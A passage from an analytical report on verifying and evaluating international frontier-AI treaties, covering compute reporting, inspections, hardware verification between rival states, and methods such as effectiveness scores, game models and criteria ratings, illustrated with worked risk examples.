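| Whistleblowers | Violations that insiders notice | Violations they don't know about or are afraid to report |

The UN board considers one system for reporting large training runs technically feasible. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. Two companies would then each provide a record. The system offers less protection when a developer owns its data centres, because the same company then provides both records.

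Inspectors can test the records by visiting sites at random. Suppose a country declares 40 large data centres and inspectors visit 10 each year. If a violation at one site continued all year and a visit was certain to expose it, they would have a 25% chance of finding it that year and a 58% chance over three years. To reach the 40% detection rate assumed in the earlier fines example, they would have to visit 16 sites a year. They would not find violations at sites the country hadn't declared.

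Outside evaluators need access to the model, which developers may be reluctant to give. The UN board describes a partial solution called confidential computing. The developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the test questions. Special hardware then runs code that both have checked, and each side sees only the result. The board warns that this protection probably isn't secure against every state.

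The board says researchers can't yet reliably verify the inner workings of frontier systems, so even an honest developer that gives inspectors full access may be unable to prove that its model is safe. Inspectors can more easily confirm that a developer ran the agreed tests and installed the agreed safeguards, which makes a process standard easier to enforce than a limit on risk.

Evaluators also need money. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main centre for testing AI models, with up to $10 million for 2026. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about seven times as much.

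### Checking a rival state

A government can accept declarations and occasional visits if it trusts its neighbours, but it needs much stronger proof if it fears a rival's secret programme. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI at the time of use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state running the system. The ratings are one researcher's judgement; a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

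Some of the equipment is fairly simple, such as tamper-detecting meters that record how much power chips use and how much data passes between them. Inspectors could add these meters to existing data centres. The readings would help to show whether a declared amount of activity was plausible, but the UN board notes that they can't reveal what the chips computed. More advanced chips might provide proof of what they had run without exposing the model. Experts disagree widely about how soon such systems could work between rival states. The most optimistic estimates are two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic view is that it is impossible.

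Barnett also points out that even a state that has declared every chip must convince its rivals that it has no others, including at military sites they can't enter. Governments expecting a treaty might also stockpile chips beforehand. New chips are easier to track because only a few factories make the most advanced ones.

Monitoring also has to expand as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a run that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 of the same chips in two years. Inspectors who watched only the largest clusters would start to miss dangerous runs, even if nobody moved or hid any chips.

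Controlling a dangerous model after training is much harder than preventing the training. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few, and that the leading published models take up only about a terabyte of storage. A state could delete its copies and still be unable to prove to a rival that none remained.

If states didn't trust any of the monitoring, they could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips had no power. Barnett treats this as a last resort, because it would also stop existing models from doing useful work on them. A moderate levy or a reporting rule wouldn't need that much assurance, but a ban on dangerous training might.

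## How analysts assess such regimes

No frontier AI treaty has a record to study, so analysts judge proposals with methods from other fields, mainly research on pollution treaties.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and removal | A target, cost curves and a forecast without the rule | The extra cost when a condition fails | Runs that miss the target produce no cost figure |
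| Game model | Players, their options and their payoffs | What self-interested players would do | An unmeasured number can reverse the result |
| Effectiveness score | Outcomes with the regime, without it and under the best possible one | The share of the possible improvement achieved | Nobody observes two of the three outcomes |
| Rating against criteria | Analysts' judgements | Grades for each proposal | The ranking depends on how much each criterion counts |
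| Survey or exercise | Participants' opinions or choices | Levels of agreement, patterns of play | Participants don't bear the consequences |

### What a benchmark for AI would need

To apply the climate modellers' test to frontier AI, an analyst would need to forecast who would train which models if there were no levy or standard. Trends in chips and training compute allow a rough forecast for the next few years.

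The analyst would also need a cost curve for safety that shows what a developer must spend to reach each level of risk. The published costs of Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's monitoring each provide only a single point, and the two safeguards address different dangers. An analyst can't tell from either figure what it would cost to halve the remaining risk.

The link from safety effort to risk is harder still to estimate. Anthropic's testers counted serious weaknesses per million attempts. To turn that rate into a chance of catastrophe, an analyst would have to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how many could build a weapon with the help they got, and how many the authorities would stop in time.

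Analysts could fill these gaps with guesses, but the resulting cost figures would look more precise than they were. Varying the guesses to see which conclusions still hold would be more useful. Some conclusions don't depend on costs at all, such as that participants can't offset an outsider's risk by spending more.

### What game models establish

A game model shows what follows from its assumptions. The race models discussed earlier prove that a uniform levy on compute can make developers less safe, but they don't show whether an actual levy would.

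Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, defend game-theoretic models by arguing that they can predict the direction of an effect correctly even when their exact predictions are wrong. A model that leaves something out will give wrong estimates both before and after a change in the rules, but if the two errors are about equal, it can still show whether the change helps.

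In some laboratory experiments, players receive a few dollars and can put some into a common pool, which grows and is then divided equally. Each player earns most by contributing nothing, so theory predicts an empty pool if players care only about money. People who play once contribute 40–60% of their money. When they play repeatedly, contributions start at around 50% and typically fall to 15–20% after five rounds. The theory underestimates how much people contribute, but it can still help to predict what makes cooperation rise or fall.

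This defence is weaker for AI races, where even the direction of an effect is often uncertain. In the model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, for example, predicting whether more expensive compute would make developers safer requires knowing θ, the exponent that links capability to the difficulty of safety. Hovi and colleagues themselves warn that small changes in assumptions, such as which player moves first, can produce very different predictions.

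Better data may eventually narrow the range for θ, but other parameters will probably stay unmeasured for longer. These include the damage from a disaster that has never happened and how much governments value being ahead, which they have reasons to hide. An analyst can still report the parameter value at which a result reverses, so that readers can judge whether the true value is above or below it.

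### The share of the possible improvement achieved

Helm and Sprinz (1999), then at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, proposed a single score for how well an international regime works:

E = (actual − no regime) / (best − no regime)

A score of 0 means the regime changed nothing, and 1 means it did as well as a perfect regime would have. The score has been tested on European agreements against acid rain. A 1985 protocol required its members to cut sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30% between 1980 and 1993. Emissions fell by 49% across the countries studied. Experts estimated that they would have fallen by 41% without the regime, while a perfect regime would have cut them by 62%. The protocol therefore scored only 0.39. A later agreement on nitrogen oxides scored 0.31.

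Research teams in ten countries interviewed experts from government, environmental groups and universities to estimate what would have happened without the sulphur regime. Another expert answered the same questions for every country, and Helm and Sprinz averaged the answers where they differed. They had only this expert's estimates for nitrogen oxides, so they advise caution about those results.

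They then assumed that, without a regime, each country would cut emissions until cutting the last tonne cost as much as the damage it prevented at home. From this they inferred how much each government cared about pollution, and they used those values to calculate the best outcome, in which countries also count the damage they do to their neighbours. The no-regime outcome and the best outcome therefore depend on the same guesses, so an error in those guesses affects both.

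The score becomes unstable when a regime could achieve little more than would happen without it. For Switzerland, experts put the cut without a regime at 55%, and the best cut was 56%. A one-point change in the Swiss estimate would move the country's score by 0.92, compared with 0.05 for the region as a whole.

The earlier example of ten AI developers shows how the score would work for frontier AI. The total yearly risk is 18.29% without a rule and 1.98% if all ten follow it, which serves here as the best outcome. If one stays outside at 2%, the total is 3.75%:

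E = (18.29 − 3.75) / (18.29 − 1.98) = 0.89

If the rule raises the outsider's risk to 10%, the total risk is 11.61% and the score falls to 0.41. If the outsider's risk would have reached 10% anyway, the total risk without the rule would have been 24.96%, and the score is 0.58. If the rule raises the outsider's risk above the break-even point of about 16.8%, the score is negative.

A regime can score high and still leave the world unsafe. If the best available safeguards could only halve each developer's risk, a regime that got all ten developers to adopt them would score 1 but leave a yearly risk of 9.6%.

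The score also depends on the unit of measurement. In the earlier example of ten states, the largest stable treaty had three members. The members and the seven outsiders together removed 16 units of risk, compared with 10 without a treaty and 100 under full cooperation. The treaty scores 0.07 when measured in units of risk and 0.12 when measured in benefits minus costs.

A treaty's own targets are a simpler benchmark but a less reliable one, because governments choose them and can choose easy ones. A treaty that required developers only to publish a safety plan could achieve perfect compliance and still score close to zero for effectiveness.

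The political scientist Oran Young argues that people disagree about what the best outcome is, and that the score leaves out side effects, so a regime that did more harm than good could still score well. For instance, an AI regime might cut the risk of catastrophe while helping governments spy on companies. Hovi and colleagues accept that the measure should eventually include more effects, but for now they prefer a score simple enough for others to check.

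Young also thinks the method can exaggerate what regimes achieve, because it assumes that countries wouldn't cooperate at all without one. Hovi and colleagues reply that the experts knew how much countries were already cooperating and took it into account. Exaggeration is a real danger for frontier AI because, as *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* points out, a great power may benefit enough from safety to provide some of it alone, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests. An analyst who assumed that every state would free-ride would credit a treaty with improvements that would have happened without it.

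### Rating proposals against criteria

Most comparisons of AI proposals rely on judgement instead of calculation. Analysts choose criteria, such as effect, cost, fairness and feasibility, and ask how well each proposal meets them.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "yes", "no" or "maybe" to rate whether eight functions of an international institution would serve each of four goals. Setting safety standards gets a "yes" for making development safer but a "no" for managing rivalry between states. Monitoring compliance gets a "maybe" for safer development and a "yes" for managing rivalry. On this view, a uniform standard without inspections would do little to reduce rivalry. The ratings don't measure how large each effect would be. Several of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such an institution would regulate.

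Ho and colleagues then assess four possible institutions qualitatively. They think a scientific panel would be worthwhile in most circumstances, but that broad membership could make it harder for it to agree on anything. A body that sets and monitors standards could be valuable if the risks are global and countries can't protect themselves alone. They expect a club of like-minded countries to reach decisions more easily, but warn that other countries may be harder to enlist later.

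In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) rates three possible memberships for a group that writes safety standards. The narrow one is the United States, the EU and nine other signatories of a 2024 declaration on AI safety. The second is the United States and China, possibly with the other signatories. The inclusive one is an existing committee of the main international standards bodies, with 39 participating members.

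| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | High | Low | High |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High |
| Inclusive | Low | High | Low |

Responsiveness means keeping up with changes in AI. The inclusive committee rates low partly because it typically revises its standards only every five years. Legitimacy depends on how many of the relevant countries and groups take part.

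Fort doesn't add up the ratings, and an analyst who did could get a different winner by changing the weights or a single rating. If high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, the narrow group and the US–China group tie at 7, ahead of the inclusive committee at 5. If legitimacy counts double, the US–China group leads with 9, and the other two have 8 each. Fort writes that exclusivity "might slightly decrease" the narrow group's legitimacy, which sounds closer to medium than low. If that rating is changed to medium, the narrow group wins under either weighting.

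Fort would give each of the three groups different work. The narrow group could agree on safety thresholds, the United States and China on incident response plans, and the inclusive committee on shared vocabulary and technical compatibility. That division seems sensible, but none of the three criteria measures how much a standard would reduce risk. The ratings also predate President Trump's rejection of global AI rules, which makes any group that includes the United States harder to assemble.

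In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) compare proposals by what each would regulate, what kind of agreement it would create, and how it would handle matters such as auditing, verification and incentives. They do not score the proposals. Most proposals use a compute threshold, but the thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. Some would let only an international laboratory train models above a second, higher threshold.

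From this review, Scholefield and colleagues develop a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test models above it during development. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. Private auditors would check developers' security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models. The United States and China would both have to join for it to work.

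This condition would be hard to apply consistently. Developers would have to convince the institutes that a model's risk was acceptable, yet the review itself reports that tests can't currently certify a system as safe. Under the same treaty, strict institutes might therefore halt most training above the threshold, while lenient ones might approve models on weak evidence.

Rating verification methods by feasibility can also distract from how well they work. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by remote sensing, inspections and devices built into chips. But customs records can show only where chips went, and checking compliance with a treaty on training also requires knowing what the chips computed.

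### Surveys and negotiation exercises

A survey can show whether experts agree on what a standard should contain. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that leading developers might adopt. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits. That suggests a common standard could build on existing agreement. But the survey covered what companies should do, and experts who support outside audits may still disagree about whether foreign inspectors should be allowed to conduct them or who should see the results.

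Surveys about what would have happened without a regime are harder to answer but more useful for scoring it. The acid rain interviews are a reasonable model, with two changes. Hovi and colleagues suggest collecting the full range of experts' estimates instead of a single average. For AI, asking experts in countries that might refuse to join would also help, because they know more about what those countries would do.

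Analysts use exercises in which people have to make decisions. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and companies developing AI over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep robust, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the outcome.

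Such games are useful for finding problems that a treaty's drafters overlooked, such as a clause that two players read differently. They are poor evidence of how likely an agreement is, because the designers decide how fast AI advances and how dangerous it becomes. Players also lose nothing if their simulated country falls behind. A more informative exercise would give the same players two versions of a treaty that differ in one condition, and repeat the comparison with many groups.

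### A strict club or a weak universal rule

Suppose governments must choose between two regimes for the ten developers. Under a strict club, four developers cut their yearly risk from 2% to 0.2%, and the other six stay outside at 2%. Under a weak universal rule, all ten cut their risk to 1.5%. Suppose also that the cost to each developer, in billions of dollars, is the square of its cut in percentage points.

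| Test | Strict club | Weak universal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly risk | 12.1% | 14.0% |
| Effectiveness score | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Total yearly risk if outsiders rise to 2.5% | 14.8% | 14.0% |
| Highest risk at any one developer | 2% | 1.5% |
| Cost per percentage point of total risk removed | $2.1bn | $0.6bn |

The club scores better on effectiveness, but it costs more than three times as much for each point of risk removed, much as Nordhaus's participation formula implies. If the club raises risk outside it even slightly, the universal rule is safer. It also does better against a thief who looks for the weakest developer.

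In a game model, the universal rule would probably be more stable than the club, since members gain little by abandoning a light duty. That could change if the club controlled the supply of chips. By Fort's criteria, the club would do better on speed and expertise, and the universal rule would do better on legitimacy.

These answers conflict because they concern different questions. An analyst who expects independent accidents and little leakage has good reason to prefer the club. Over a longer period, the choice also depends on how each regime develops, which the numbers in the table don't measure. The club might attract members or provoke rivals, and the universal rule might become stricter or stay weak for decades.

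### How to judge a proposal

An analyst should first define success precisely enough to test whether the regime achieves it. "A total yearly risk below 5% for ten years, with no major member leaving" meets that standard even if the estimates are rough, but "safer AI" is too vague. The definition should also include a cost limit if governments would abandon the regime above a certain price.

Analysts next define the no-regime case, before looking at the proposal's results. That case should include the safeguards that developers would adopt anyway and the national laws already in force. If those safeguards and laws would have brought all ten developers down to 1.5%, the regime with an outsider at 10% would score 0.20 instead of 0.41. Last year's risk would be the wrong comparison because frontier AI changes too quickly.

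The analyst can then test each condition separately. For the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, that means asking what happens if China stays out, if one country's institute is more lenient than another's, or if an institute accepts only one kind of safeguard. The last question matters because inspectors may approve only the safeguards they know how to check, even though the treaty doesn't prescribe one.

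Finally, the analyst should test the failures together, because one can cause another. In the ten-developer example, suppose one developer stays outside the regime with a risk of 2%, discounts lead two others to cut their risk only to 1%, and a prescribed method leaves compliant developers at 0.6% instead of 0.2%.

| What fails | Total yearly risk | Effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0% | 1.00 |
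| Participation | 3.8% | 0.89 |
| Uniform pricing | 3.5% | 0.90 |
| Technology choice | 5.8% | 0.76 |
| All three | 7.9% | 0.64 |
| All three, and two more developers leave | 10.5% | 0.48 |

Adding the separate increases would give a total risk of about 9.2%. When all three conditions fail independently, the total is lower, at 7.9%, because a developer outside the rule isn't also harmed by a bad prescribed method. But developers that pay the full rate for an expensive method while their rivals get discounts have a reason to leave. If two of them do, the total rises to 10.5%, above the 9.2% from adding the separate increases.

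This regime misses the 5% target when technology choice fails, and also when participation and uniform pricing fail together, which brings the total to about 5.3%. An analyst who tested the conditions only one at a time would find just the first case. Three conditions give only eight combinations, so analysts should check all of them.
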